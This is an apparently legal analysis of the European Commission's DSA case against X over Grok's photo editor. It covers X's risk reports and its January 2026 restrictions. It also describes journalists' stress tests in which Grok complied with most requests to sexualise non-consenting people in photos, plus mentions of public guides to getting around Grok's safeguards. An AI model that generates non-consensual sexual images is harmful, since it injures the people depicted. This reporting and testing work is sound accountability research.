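Article 34 of the DSA requires X to assess the risks of its service every year and before it launches certain new features. The Commission is investigating whether X did this for Grok. X has published three yearly risk reports, and the latest does not mention Grok, although people could already use Grok to generate pictures and edit photos by then. The omission looks bad for X but is not conclusive, because X may have made a separate assessment that it never published, or it may argue that Grok lies outside the service it has to assess.

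### What Article 34 requires

The provider of a very large online platform must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks in the EU. These can stem from the design or functioning of the service and its related systems, or from the way people use it. X therefore has to think about misuse as well as faults in its own software. The assessment must cover four categories:

- the spread of illegal content
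- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as human dignity, privacy, freedom of expression and the rights of the child
- negative effects on civic debate, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and the protection of minors, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being

For risks other than illegal content, the law expressly covers "foreseeable" as well as actual effects, so a platform cannot wait until the harm occurs. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act* lists illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to well-being as risks in the Grok case, but introduces them with the word "including", which leaves room for others. Undressing someone in a photo also affects her dignity and privacy, which are fundamental rights.

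The platform must examine how its own design affects each risk. Article 34(2) lists five factors: recommender systems and "any other relevant algorithmic system", content moderation, the terms of use and their enforcement, the systems for choosing advertisements, and the provider's use of data. The platform must also consider deliberate manipulation, how fast illegal content could spread, and differences between regions and languages. An image generator fits most naturally under "any other relevant algorithmic system". X (2025) left that phrase out of its summary of the five factors in its latest report, which listed only recommender systems under the first factor, although it mentioned algorithmic systems in its general description of the duty.

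The platform then has to weigh how severe and how probable each risk is. The DSA's recitals, its explanatory opening paragraphs, suggest considering how many people a harm could affect and how hard it would be to undo. X's *Report Setting Out the Results of Twitter International Unlimited Company Risk Assessment* (2023) used similar criteria and added how often the harm could occur. Even a rare harm can need serious attention if it can't be reversed, as with sexual deepfakes, which people can copy before the platform deletes them. The DSA gives no formula for combining severity and probability. Knight Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) notes that each platform has largely taken its own approach and that the assessments contain few specific metrics.

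X's two most recent yearly reports date from August and describe the service as it stood at the end of June. On that timetable, the photo-editing feature launched in late December 2025 would first have appeared in the summer 2026 assessment, about eight months later. The public has to wait even longer to see the reports. According to *DSA risk assessment reports* (Albert, 2024), platforms began publishing their first ones only in late November 2024.

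The ad hoc assessment closes this gap, because a platform must make one before it deploys functions "likely to have a critical impact" on its systemic risks. The law does not define "critical". *The Commission Moves on Grok*, a legal commentary from MediaLaws, describes the test as whether new functions "significantly alter a platform's risk profile", which sounds like a lower bar. X could argue that the December feature met neither test, because Grok could already edit uploaded photos and the new button only saved users a step. But images from @grok rose fourteenfold afterward, which suggests the change was large. The Commission still has to judge the feature by what X could have expected before the launch.

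X may have been required to assess Grok's risks well before December 2025, for instance when it brought Grok to the EU or when Grok gained image generation. The Commission refers to "Grok's functionalities" in the plural, so it could find that X breached this duty at one of these launches but not at another.

### Sending the report to the Commission

Article 42(4) of the DSA also required X to send the report on its Article 34 assessment to the Commission and the national Digital Services Coordinator "without undue delay upon completion". The press release, which IT-Online reprinted, cites Article 42(2) for this duty, probably by mistake, since that paragraph covers what platforms must disclose about content moderation, such as the number of moderators and their language skills. The formal decision that opened the proceedings determines the legal basis, and it may cite the right paragraph.

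The press release also merges two deadlines. X had to assess the risks before deployment, but under Article 42(4) the deadline for sending the report depends on when the report is completed. X might therefore have complied if it finished a report the day before a launch and sent it a few days later. If the feature required an assessment and X never sent a report, it did not comply.

Some accounts of the case go further than the Commission has. heise's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* states as fact that X made no risk assessment before integrating Grok, which the Commission is trying to establish. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, writes that X "will be required" to submit an ad hoc report. According to the press release, the Commission is investigating whether X submitted one before deployment, a deadline that has already passed.

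The Commission should be able to establish fairly easily whether X assessed Grok's risks before deployment, because it knows whether it received a report. Article 34(3) requires X to keep the supporting documents for at least three years and hand them over on request. If X assessed the photo editor in December 2025, it must keep those documents until at least December 2028, two years after the retention order ends.

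### Three yearly reports without Grok

In December 2026 Vergnolle summarised her forthcoming study of how the DSA's rules on systemic risk should have helped prevent the scandal. She found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok or assessed it as a risk. The omission matters much more for some years than for others.

The 2023 report describes X as of about 31 July 2023, three months before xAI released Grok, so X could hardly have included Grok. X's second report, under the same title (2024), describes the service as of about 30 June 2024. X could have assessed Grok by then, but the chatbot had been available in the EU for only about a month and could not yet generate images.

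The omission of Grok is hardest to defend in the 2025 report, which covers July 2024 to June 2025. In that period xAI added image generation and then photo editing to Grok. X lists posts, Community Notes, Spaces, Communities, X Live and the Premium subscription among the platform's features, but the public text never mentions Grok. X redacted parts of the report, including many figures, so the Commission's copy may contain more. But it would be odd for X to black out every reference to a product it was advertising to the public.

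X discussed generative AI only as a general trend. It noted in 2025 that new AI models made people more likely to create illegal or abusive images, "which may then be disseminated on our Platform". This describes images made elsewhere and then uploaded to X, but with Grok, people could both make the images and share them on X itself.

X also knew from experience that such images could cause harm. In early 2024, AI-generated nude images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the platform. X reported that staff searched for the images around the clock, suspended accounts and temporarily blocked searches for her name. It later clarified how moderators should apply its rules to deepfakes and updated its harassment guidelines to cover unwanted sexualisation with AI. X therefore cannot easily claim that sexual deepfakes were unforeseeable, although this experience concerned one very famous woman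 and images that X had not helped to make.

In both the 2024 and 2025 reports, X wrote that it had "incorporated and followed" a process for identifying features likely to have a critical impact before their deployment. This statement may become important for X's defence. X did not say which features had gone through the process or what it had concluded about them. If it followed the process for Grok, there should be a record of either an assessment or a decision that Grok did not need one. Such a decision would help X only if the reasoning was sound.

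### How X rated the spread of CSAM as a low risk

Vergnolle also criticises X for classifying the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item" in one of its reports. X gave it that rating in both 2024 and 2025. X first rates each risk's probability and severity as if it had no safeguards, then combines that with a rating of the strength of its safeguards, which it calls controls, to get a "residual" risk. The "low" rating is for residual risk, so it does not mean that X considered such material rare or harmless.

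The 2025 report rates the risks in the Grok case as follows. On X's scale, "managed" controls are stronger than "defined" ones.

| Risk | Probability | Severity | Risk without controls | Controls | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of CSAM | Likely to almost certain | High | High | Managed | Low |
| Gender-based violence | Likely | High | High | Defined | Medium |
| Public health and well-being | Possible | High | Medium | Defined | Low |

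The low rating for CSAM therefore depends on X's confidence in its controls. Many of these rely on hashes, digital fingerprints that let software recognise copies of images already identified as CSAM. X also scans for other signs of abuse and permanently suspends most offenders. These controls may be a reasonable basis for rating the risk from known material, but hash matching can't recognise a newly generated image because its hash isn't on any list.

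Another weakness in X's method is that it estimates probability largely from the number of posts and accounts X has already acted against, and the reach of a harm largely from users' reports, which X concedes are "not a perfect measure". If X fails to detect a kind of abuse, it records few removals and the risk looks smaller. A woman who doesn't know that an image of her exists cannot report it. No feature has produced removals or reports before its launch, so the method is of little use for assessing new ones.

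The 2025 report supports another of Vergnolle's criticisms, that X takes a narrow view of protecting minors. X mainly considered whether children on the platform might see harmful content. It rated the reach of this harm as moderate, partly because only 381,592 of its logged-in users in the EU, or 0.6%, were under 18. That count excludes children who don't use X but appear in photos posted there, for example by a parent. X did assess the sexual exploitation of children separately, under CSAM, so it did not ignore these children altogether.

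### Assessing the photo editor before launch

X could see before the launch that the photo editor would let users alter other people's pictures without their consent. X's ratings from August 2025 are a starting point for working out how this would affect the three risks the Commission names.

For **illegal content**, X would have had to determine which images the editor could produce that break EU or national law, and how often it would produce them. Testers could have asked Grok to undress people in photos, including people who looked like teenagers, and counted how often it complied. They would have had to repeat the tests in several EU languages and with indirect requests, such as for transparent clothing. X would also have had to check whether its software could detect new images, which have no known fingerprint, and decide whom to punish when @grok posted the image instead of the user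 who wrote the prompt.

If hash matching missed most of the new images, X could hardly have kept rating its controls against CSAM as "managed". Elsewhere in the 2025 report, X rates a high risk with "defined" controls as a medium residual risk. Lowering the CSAM controls to "defined" would therefore have raised the residual risk from low to medium, even if the editor had not made such images more common.

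To assess the risk of **gender-based violence**, X would have had to ask, among other things, whether most requests to remove clothes would target women. It would also have had to ask whether a woman could stop Grok from editing her photos by blocking the person who asked, or only by taking the photos down. X had already recognised that people may censor themselves after such abuse, so it would have had to consider whether women would stop posting pictures. X already had a partnership with StopNCII, a service that helps people keep intimate images off the internet, and could have put these questions to it.

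X had rated the risk of non-consensual nudity as high before controls. It had rated its controls as only "defined" because "there is no proactive enforcement". X was about to offer a tool that could produce a type of abuse it knew it was not actively looking for. If the editor raised the probability of that abuse from "likely" to "almost certain", the risk before controls would become "critical". X already rated the risk of hate speech as critical, because it considered hate speech almost certain and of high severity. X's rating for terrorist content shows that a critical risk with "defined" controls leaves a high residual risk, which X treats as a top priority.

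The "critical" rating comes from X's own scale and does not mean the same as "critical impact" in Article 34. But if X's method moved a risk into its highest band, X would struggle to argue that the feature did not need an ad hoc assessment.

To assess the risk to **physical and mental well-being**, X would have had to consider people other than its users. The 2025 report discusses people who encounter harmful posts, spend too much time online or search for material about self-harm. The photo editor poses the greatest risk to the person in the picture, who may not have an account. X would have had to consider how it affects people to find a sexual image of themselves beneath their own post, where friends and colleagues could see it, and whether the harm would end when X deleted the image. X had rated the probability of harm to well-being as "possible" because it had found no clear link between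 abusive posts and effects on health. For a public sexual image of an identifiable woman, "likely" seems a fairer estimate, and it would raise the residual risk from low to medium under X's method.

Probability also depends on how many people use the feature. @grok was posting about 35,000 images a day just before the surge. Imagine that one request in 20 asked Grok to undress a real person, and that Grok complied with one in five of these. The calculation would be:

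- 35,000 × 1/20 × 1/5 = 350 images a day
- 350 × 365 ≈ 128,000 images a year

The two fractions are invented, but X could have estimated both from past requests and from tests. Even if Grok had refused 80% of the abusive requests and its use had not grown, it would still have made a very large number of sexual deepfakes.

The risk was not hard to foresee, and the two most relevant facts, the Taylor Swift episode and the lack of proactive enforcement, were in X's own reports. Even a careful assessment could not have predicted the exact size of the surge and might have underestimated the feature's popularity, but Article 34 requires diligence rather than an accurate forecast.

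### Whether Grok belongs to X's service

X had to assess Grok only if Grok falls within Article 34, which covers the designated service, its "related systems" and how people use the service. X says its 2025 report covers the "designated service" of XIUC, X's provider in the EU, but does not explain whether Grok is part of that service. X does not argue in any of the three reports that Grok is a separate product. Vergnolle, relying partly on corporate law, concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it either way.

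Article 34 does not require a platform to own its related systems. This counts against X's most obvious argument, that xAI, a different company from XIUC, developed Grok. If ownership were required, a platform could avoid assessing its recommender system by using one that another company owns. X's own practice also counts against the argument. X lists PhotoDNA, image-matching software that Microsoft developed, among its controls against CSAM. If X includes another company's software among the controls that reduce its risks, it should also assess the risks that such software adds.

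The answer may still differ between the forms of Grok, because people use them in different ways.

The **@grok account** is the easiest to classify, because its images are posts on X. Article 34 also covers risks from the use of the service, and an account that posts thousands of images an hour is using it. X would therefore gain little by arguing that @grok is just another company's account, like the many other automated accounts on the platform. That argument would also be hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that X itself deployed Grok on its platform.

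The Grok tab inside X is a somewhat harder case, because conversations there are private and the DSA defines an online platform as a service that disseminates information to the public. X could argue that a private chatbot is a different kind of service that shares an app with the social network. But users open the tab within X and can post the results there in a few steps. X has also covered private functions in earlier assessments, where it examined the risk of child abuse in direct messages.

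X's case is strongest for the separate Grok app and website, which people can use without visiting X. The Commission has not designated them as a very large online platform (VLOP). Bellissens writes that both X and Grok are subject to the DSA, but that the special duties of VLOPs apply to Grok only through X. Similarly, heise explains that the Commission relied on Grok's close link with X because the AI Act was not yet fully in force in January 2026, which left the Commission without direct leverage over AI systems like Grok.

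The "Edit Image" button on X sent users to Grok's website, so the photo editor involved both. Even if the website is a separate service, X would have had to assess the button, which was part of X's design, and the pictures people brought back, which became content on X. On this view, images that never left the Grok app would fall outside the duty.

An assessment of one form of Grok would not necessarily have covered the others. By 14 January 2026, X had announced restrictions for the @grok account but none for the chatbot, according to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow. The same request could therefore produce different results in each.

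Vergnolle wants the Commission to define what counts as a related system, so that platforms cannot choose to leave integrated services out of their assessments. The Commission could find a breach without defining the term. It is investigating Grok's functions "in the X service", and it could base a decision on @grok and the editing button alone, leaving the status of the separate app for another case.

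## The duty to reduce the risk, and what X did

Besides assessing their systemic risks, very large online platforms must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective mitigation measures" against them under Article 35(1) of the DSA. X restricted Grok in several steps in January 2026, after the images had spread. The Commission suspects that X did too little, and in June journalists were still finding sexual images of real people made with Grok.

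### What Article 35 requires

Article 35, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires a platform to tailor its measures to the specific risks it identified under Article 34 and to consider how those measures affect fundamental rights. The measures must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", but the article doesn't define these terms. Recital 86 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) links proportionality to the provider's economic capacity and the need to avoid unnecessary restrictions on the use of the service.

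X could therefore restrict Grok too much as well as too little. Blocking all edits to pictures of people would stop the undressing, but also a great deal of harmless editing. Other users would lose very little if X blocked only edits that undress real people or put them in sexual poses.

"Effective" can hardly mean perfect, since any filter will get some requests wrong, and the DSA sets no acceptable failure rate. But even a low failure rate can let through many images if there are enough requests. A filter that misses 1% of abusive requests lets through ten images if users make 1,000 such requests, and 10,000 if they make a million.

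Article 35(1) lists eleven kinds of measures that a platform "may" take "where applicable", so X did not break the law merely by leaving one out. Seven of them fit an image generator fairly well:

| Measure | What it could mean for Grok |
|---|---|
| (a) Changing design or features | Refusing to undress real people; letting users exclude their photos from editing |
| (b) Changing and enforcing the terms of use | Suspending people who request abusive images |
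| (c) Improving moderation | Removing reported images quickly, including copies that open through a direct link |
| (d) Testing and adapting algorithms | Trying abusive requests before launch and after each update |
| (f) Strengthening internal processes and resources | Employing enough safety staff, with clear contacts between X and xAI |
| (j) Protecting children | Refusing sexualised edits of anyone who might be a minor |
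| (k) Marking realistic fakes | Putting a visible label on altered photos |

The first of these is the most valuable here because it can prevent an image from being made, whereas moderation starts once the image exists. Labelling would help least. A label identifies a picture as fake, which is useful if the picture shows a politician taking a bribe. But a sexual deepfake can humiliate the woman in it even when everyone knows it is fake, and people who saw @grok's replies already knew that Grok had made the pictures.

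The Commission suspects X of breaching both Article 34 and Article 35, according to the press release on IT-Online. X might argue that Article 35 covers only risks "identified" under Article 34, and that it had never identified Grok as one. That reading would reward platforms for not looking for risks. It would also be hard to reconcile with X's own 2025 report, which had already rated non-consensual nudity as a high risk before controls.

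### Grok's safeguards before January 2026

The most detailed public account is *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, by the Washington Post journalists Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, published in February 2026. They interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, some anonymously, and obtained internal documents. Musk, xAI and X did not answer their detailed questions.

Two of the Post's sources said that xAI's AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens in similar roles. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, so the figure does not include everyone who dealt with sexual content, or X's own moderators. Vergnolle attributes the figure to internal documents, but the Post attributed it to these two people. In early December, shortly before X launched the photo editor,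 three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced they were leaving.

Siddiqui and colleagues also reported in the Post that safety teams at X repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. The teams had trouble finding out whom to contact at xAI. One person who worked with Grok's image generator said that requests to "undress" someone had been common since the spring of 2025, and had the impression that Grok complied about 90% of the time. Users were also complaining publicly, and a June 2025 post about the problem got more than 27 million views.

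xAI had meanwhile relaxed its approach to sexual material. It had originally told staff on several teams to skip such material when reviewing Grok's output, so that the chatbot would not learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025 this had changed, and the person working on the image generator was told that labelling AI-made nudes was fine. Allowing adult content does not itself breach Article 35, since fictional nudity is legal in much of the EU. It does make it more important that the software can tell a real person from an invented one, and an adult from a child.

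Less is publicly known about what testing xAI did. The Verge reported that the company released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 and published the model card, a document describing a model's safety tests, more than a month later. The delay suggests that safety paperwork was not a priority, but it doesn't show whether anyone tested the photo editor.

Oregon and Virginia make more serious claims in the lawsuits they filed on 23 November 2026. Oregon alleges that Grok lacked several protections the state considers standard in the industry, including adequate testing for misuse before release, filters on prompts and images, independent evaluations, and monitoring of how users got around restrictions (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). The courts have not ruled on these allegations, and the company says it has strong safeguards. The Commission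 can check the allegations itself by asking X for its test records.

Oregon also cites a rise in the reports of suspected child exploitation that xAI and X Corp. sent to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. The companies sent 116,850 reports in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026, an increase of 88%. The state presents this as evidence of weak safeguards, but the reports aren't limited to images made by Grok, and better detection would also increase their number.

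The quality of the reports may be a better guide to X's and xAI's moderation. xAI had submitted more than 135,000 reports since the beginning of 2025, but investigators could initially act on fewer than 13,500 because the others lacked necessary information. The complaint takes these figures from data provided to Congress. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, traces the criticism to the center itself, so the state is not its only source.

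### What X changed in January 2026

X first responded by warning its users. In the first days of January, its Safety account said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The warning covered only illegal content and did not change what Grok would produce. Genevieve Oh still counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour on 5 and 6 January. On 6 January, the Associated Press reported a backlash from governments around the world (Chan (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*).

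On 9 January X restricted image editing to paying users, according to a timeline by Futurism (2026). X argued that this would make it easier to hold accountable those who abused the tool, presumably because payment details help to identify them. The restriction probably reduced the number of people who could use Grok to undress others in images, but subscribers could still do this to anyone. The British prime minister's office objected that X had merely made the ability to create unlawful images a paid extra, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s X Says It Will (Sort of) Crack Down*.

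It also covered only part of Grok. The image tools stayed free on the separate app and website, and Gizmodo reported that its journalists could still use them with a free account in the Grok tab on X after 14 January.

**The block on revealing clothing.** On 14 January X announced "technological measures" to stop the @grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Unlike the earlier steps, the block limited what Grok would make, and it applied to paying subscribers too. It dealt with the most public form of the abuse, the pictures that appeared directly under a woman's own post, but X announced it only for the @grok account.

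According to the same statement, X would stop all users from using @grok or the Grok tab to generate images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". Siddiqui and colleagues reported that xAI said it would do the same in the Grok app, and found that users in the United States could still make such images in the app.

X did not list the jurisdictions, so it is unclear how much the block did in the EU, where national laws differed and an EU-wide ban on AI "nudification" tools began to apply only in December 2026. The approach has a more basic weakness under the DSA, because the Commission's case also covers gender-based violence and harm to well-being, and a picture can contribute to both in a country where making it is not a crime.

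| Step | @grok on X | Grok tab on X | Separate app and website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, early January | No technical change | No technical change | No technical change |
| Paying users only, 9 January | Yes | Still free | Still free |
| No editing into revealing clothing, 14 January | Yes, for everyone | Not announced | Not announced |
| Block by country, 14 January | Where illegal | Where illegal | Where illegal (app) |

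X had let the Commission know what changes were coming. Before X published its statement, Commission spokesperson Regnier said that officials would assess the changes carefully. If the changes proved ineffective, the Commission would "not hesitate to use the full enforcement toolbox" of the DSA, according to Reuters' *EU will carefully assess X’s promised changes to Grok, spokesperson says* (2026).

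### How well the restrictions worked

Journalists found gaps almost immediately. On 15 January, Gizmodo asked Grok's website for an image of Musk in a bikini and got one, and the site would then remove the bikini. PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* reported that the separate Grok Imagine app was still generating explicit images.

The most systematic test was Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), published on 3 February. Nine reporters, six men and three women, uploaded fully clothed photos of themselves and one another to the Grok chatbot and asked it to show the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They invented stories in which the person was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not consented, and sometimes added that the person was shy or had been abused.

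The results appear in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*:

| Round | Requests | Sexualised images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first round, the reporters had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17 they had said that the images would be used to degrade the person. In one case Grok continued even after a reporter wrote that the man in the photo had seen the pictures and was crying.

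The fall from 82% to 67% may mean that xAI had tightened the safeguards, but with so few requests the difference could easily be chance. The companies did not say whether they had changed anything between the rounds. Grok described only seven of the 24 requests that did not produce the image as inappropriate. In other cases it gave an error message, did not respond or made a picture of somebody else.

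The reporters put the same or nearly the same requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time. This may be the most important result for the Article 35 case, because it shows that companies could already build image tools that refused such requests. X would struggle to argue that a comparable safeguard was technically impossible or unreasonable.

The test has limits as evidence against X. Reuters did not ask for full nudity or sex acts, so the images were not necessarily illegal. The reporters worked from the United States and Britain, so they did not test the country-based block in the EU. They also found that the public @grok account was no longer producing nearly as many images, so the restriction there seems to have had an effect. The large counts described earlier all stop by 8 January, so they can't be used to measure that effect.

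Grok may also have protected women better than men. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes safeguards that stopped the more obvious requests but still failed for pictures of men. Two thirds of the Reuters reporters were men, and the published results don't separate the pictures by sex. If Grok was stricter about women, the overall success rates overstate how often it would have undressed a woman.

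Later reviews looked at what people had made with Grok instead of sending it new requests. In April 2026 NBC News' *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes* reported finding dozens of AI-generated sexualised images of real women that users had posted to X over the previous month. That is far fewer than January's millions, although reporters searching by hand will find only some of such images. The images matter to the Commission's case because they were on X itself. X's Safety account responded that X strictly prohibited users from making such deepfakes or using its tools to undress real people.

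In June, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) reviewed hundreds of public links to Grok Imagine creations on Grok.com. Dozens led to sexualised images or videos, some photorealistic and others animated. Some showed real women without their consent, including celebrities and the American politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The links gave no creation dates, so some of the images could predate the January restrictions. But users had shared some of the links on X within days of the review, so at least those are connected to the platform.

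The images disappeared after WIRED contacted the companies, and X removed the links on its platform for breaking its policies. The companies could therefore recognise the violation once someone pointed it out, but had not found it themselves. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that public guides to getting around Grok's restrictions were also circulating by then. Safety teams routinely monitor such guides and close the gaps they describe.

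In the most recent tests, Virginia's investigators tried Grok shortly before the state sued in November 2026 and got inconsistent results, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). This is one side's account in a lawsuit, and X may apply different restrictions in Virginia than in the EU. If accurate, it suggests that the safeguards were better than in January but still unreliable.

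### X's defence

X and xAI mainly blame the people who misused Grok. In January Musk said Grok refused to make anything illegal, that "adversarial hacking" of its prompts might sometimes produce something unexpected, and that the company fixed such bugs immediately. In July xAI sued a man in South Carolina whom it accused of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material in breach of its terms of service. It said he had written prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, this was apparently the first time an AI company had sued a user over its own system's output.

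The company gave its fullest defence in response to the state lawsuits on 23 November. Silverman reported that a spokesperson called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said people had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". The spokesperson said the company had "acted promptly" to tighten its protections when it learned of the misuse, and had kept adjusting them as abusers changed tactics. The company also said its software screens every prompt before Grok generates an image and checks every image afterwards.

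The Reuters reporters needed only to ask in ordinary language, and they often told Grok outright that the person had not consented, so "hacking" is a poor description of what they did. Some other users certainly did try to defeat the safeguards, and anyone who makes child sexual abuse material is responsible for it.

Blaming users is also a weak defence under the DSA, because Article 34 covers misuse. A user can be guilty of a crime while the platform is in breach for making the crime too easy. X would have to show that its safeguards were good enough to deal with the misuse it could expect.

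The statement about screening prompts and images is more relevant because Article 35 covers design measures of this kind. But the spokesperson described the screening in the present tense and did not say whether it was in place when X launched the photo editor in December 2025. Whether X acted "promptly" also depends on the starting point. The 14 January restrictions came 16 days after CCDH's count began, but about seven months after the June 2025 post that drew 27 million views.

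The Commission heard X's case before opening its investigation. On 26 January, an unnamed official told reporters that the Commission had not been convinced by X's measures and that X did not have "effective mitigating measures" to reduce the risk on its platform, according to Rankin (2026) in *EU launches inquiry into X over sexually explicit images*. The official's remark came at the start of the case and was not a finding, and it does not cover anything X has improved since.

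### Whether a later fix can make up for a bad launch

X's best argument is that Article 35 sets no deadline for putting measures in place. Companies reassess their risks every year and adjust their safeguards as they learn, and nobody can foresee every form of misuse. On this view, a platform that finds a problem and fixes it within weeks is acting in line with the law's purpose.

That argument is weak because the evidence suggests X had reason to expect the misuse. X's own risk report described sexual deepfakes as a growing problem, and its safety staff had warned management about Grok in particular, if the Post's sources are right. Requiring an ad hoc assessment before launch would also serve little purpose if a platform could identify a serious risk, launch anyway and add the safeguards after people had been harmed.

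The more natural reading is that fixing a breach later does not undo it. If X launched the editor without adequate safeguards, it was in breach from the launch until it put effective ones in place.

X's earlier DSA case supports the same conclusion. After the Commission fined it in December 2025, X agreed to improve its advertising repository and give researchers better access to data, with an outside auditor to check the changes, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan*. Those changes addressed the breach but did not undo the finding that it had occurred. The comparison is imperfect because X made the changes after a decision, whereas it restricted Grok before the Commission opened a case. The Commission could also accept binding commitments from X on Grok and close the case without finding a breach, so a good fix could still help X a lot.

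X's quick response in January may even count against it. It announced the block on revealing clothing about three weeks after launching the photo editor, which suggests the block was not very difficult or expensive to build. X could reply that its engineers knew what to block only after seeing what people asked for. Its internal records should show whether anyone proposed such a block before the launch and, if so, why X went ahead without it.

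## How the investigation works and where it stands

By early December 2026, just over ten months into the Grok investigation, the Commission had not issued preliminary findings, imposed interim measures or accepted any commitments from X on Grok. This is not unusually slow, since the Commission took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings in comparable cases against TikTok and Meta.

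### From evidence to decision

Once the Commission has opened a case, it has to collect evidence. Articles 67 to 69 of the DSA cover requests for information, interviews and inspections, according to an outline of the law by EMR (2022), a German media law institute.

The Commission usually relies on requests for information. X can be fined for a wrong or misleading answer to a simple request, and also for not answering if the Commission makes the request by formal decision. The Commission issued such a decision to X in January 2025, in the older case. Interviews require the interviewee's consent, but they could be valuable here because former employees of X and xAI have already talked to journalists about Grok's safeguards. In an inspection, officials can enter a company's premises, copy its records and ask staff to explain how its algorithms work.

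If the evidence supports the suspicion, the Commission sends the company preliminary findings. The company can then examine the documents in the Commission's file and reply in writing, as the Commission explained to Meta on 3 December. The Commission can base its final decision only on objections the company has had a chance to answer. If officials found a new breach late in the Grok case, they would have to let X respond to it before deciding on it.

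While the company prepares its reply, the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national coordinators. The Board's opinion is not binding. In X's first case, the Board judged X's plan for fixing its breaches insufficient on 15 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission still accepted the plan a month later, after clarifying several points that X must take into account.

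The Commission can end a case by adopting a non-compliance decision, making commitments offered by the company binding, or closing the case because it found no breach. On 5 December 2025, it fined X partly over its advertising repository and accepted binding commitments from TikTok, which avoided a fine over its own repository by promising to improve it within 12 months, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. X could also offer commitments on Grok, but the Commission doesn't have to accept them.

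No step of the investigation has a legal deadline, and a decision can come long after preliminary findings. The Commission took almost 17 months to move from preliminary findings to a decision in X's first case, and ten months in its case against the online shop Temu. If it issued preliminary findings on Grok in January 2027, similar intervals would put the decision between November 2027 and June 2028.

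### Ireland's role

Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, supports the investigation, but the Commission runs the case and decides it. National coordinators lost their DSA powers over the suspected breaches when the case opened, so that two regulators would not investigate the same conduct and reach different conclusions.

This changed little in practice for Grok, because Article 56(2) already gave the Commission sole power to enforce the duties on systemic risk, as Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* explains. The rule matters more in the 2023 case, which also covers X's system for reporting illegal content. National authorities normally share responsibility for enforcing the rules on such systems.

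Anyone in the EU can still complain about a breach of the DSA to the coordinator in their own country, according to the January press release on IT-Online. Such complaints can become evidence. The Commission's December findings against Meta relied partly on complaints it had received from the Irish, Czech and Austrian coordinators.

### Why the Commission threatened interim measures

Interim measures let the Commission act before it has proved its case. Prighter's *Article 70 Interim measures* gives the legal test, which has three parts:

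- The Commission has opened proceedings that could end in a non-compliance decision.
- The matter is urgent because of "the risk of serious damage for the recipients of the service".
- There is a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

An order must also have an end date, although the Commission can renew it. According to Recital 142 of the DSA, such orders are meant to prevent developments that a final decision could hardly reverse. Sexual deepfakes fit that description well, because a decision two years later can't remove copies that other people have saved.

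The Commission met the first condition by opening the case on 26 January. It could cite millions of sexualised images as evidence of serious damage, and an official said that day that X lacked effective measures against the risk. It is less certain whether this amounted to a prima facie breach, but the Commission had enough grounds for a credible threat. For example, it could have ordered X to stop letting users edit photos of people until it had better safeguards.

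In the DSA, "recipients" means people who use the service, so X could have argued that damage to a woman in a deepfake did not count if she had no X account. That argument would have been weak in practice, because users took many of the photos from posts by women who were on X.

The Commission had threatened interim measures before, when it opened a case against TikTok on 22 April 2024 over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. It suspected, among other things, that TikTok had not assessed the app's risks before launch, the same duty that is at issue with Grok. TikTok suspended the rewards two days after the case opened. The Commission closed the case in August, after 105 days, by making TikTok's commitments binding, according to its list of enforcement actions.

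The Commission was vaguer with X. It threatened to act unless X made "meaningful adjustments", but did not say which ones or by when. It has imposed no interim measures on X, according to the enforcement list updated on 6 November 2026.

X's earlier restrictions are a likely reason the Commission did not order interim measures. The @grok account was producing far fewer sexualised images by late January, so the Commission would have found it harder to show urgency. The need for interim measures had been greatest in the first two weeks of January, before the case opened. But the Grok chatbot was still making such images when Reuters tested it in late January, and journalists were finding new ones on X in April. The Commission could probably have defended a narrow order covering the remaining gaps. A list of required changes with a deadline would have given X less room to delay.

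### What happened between January and December 2026

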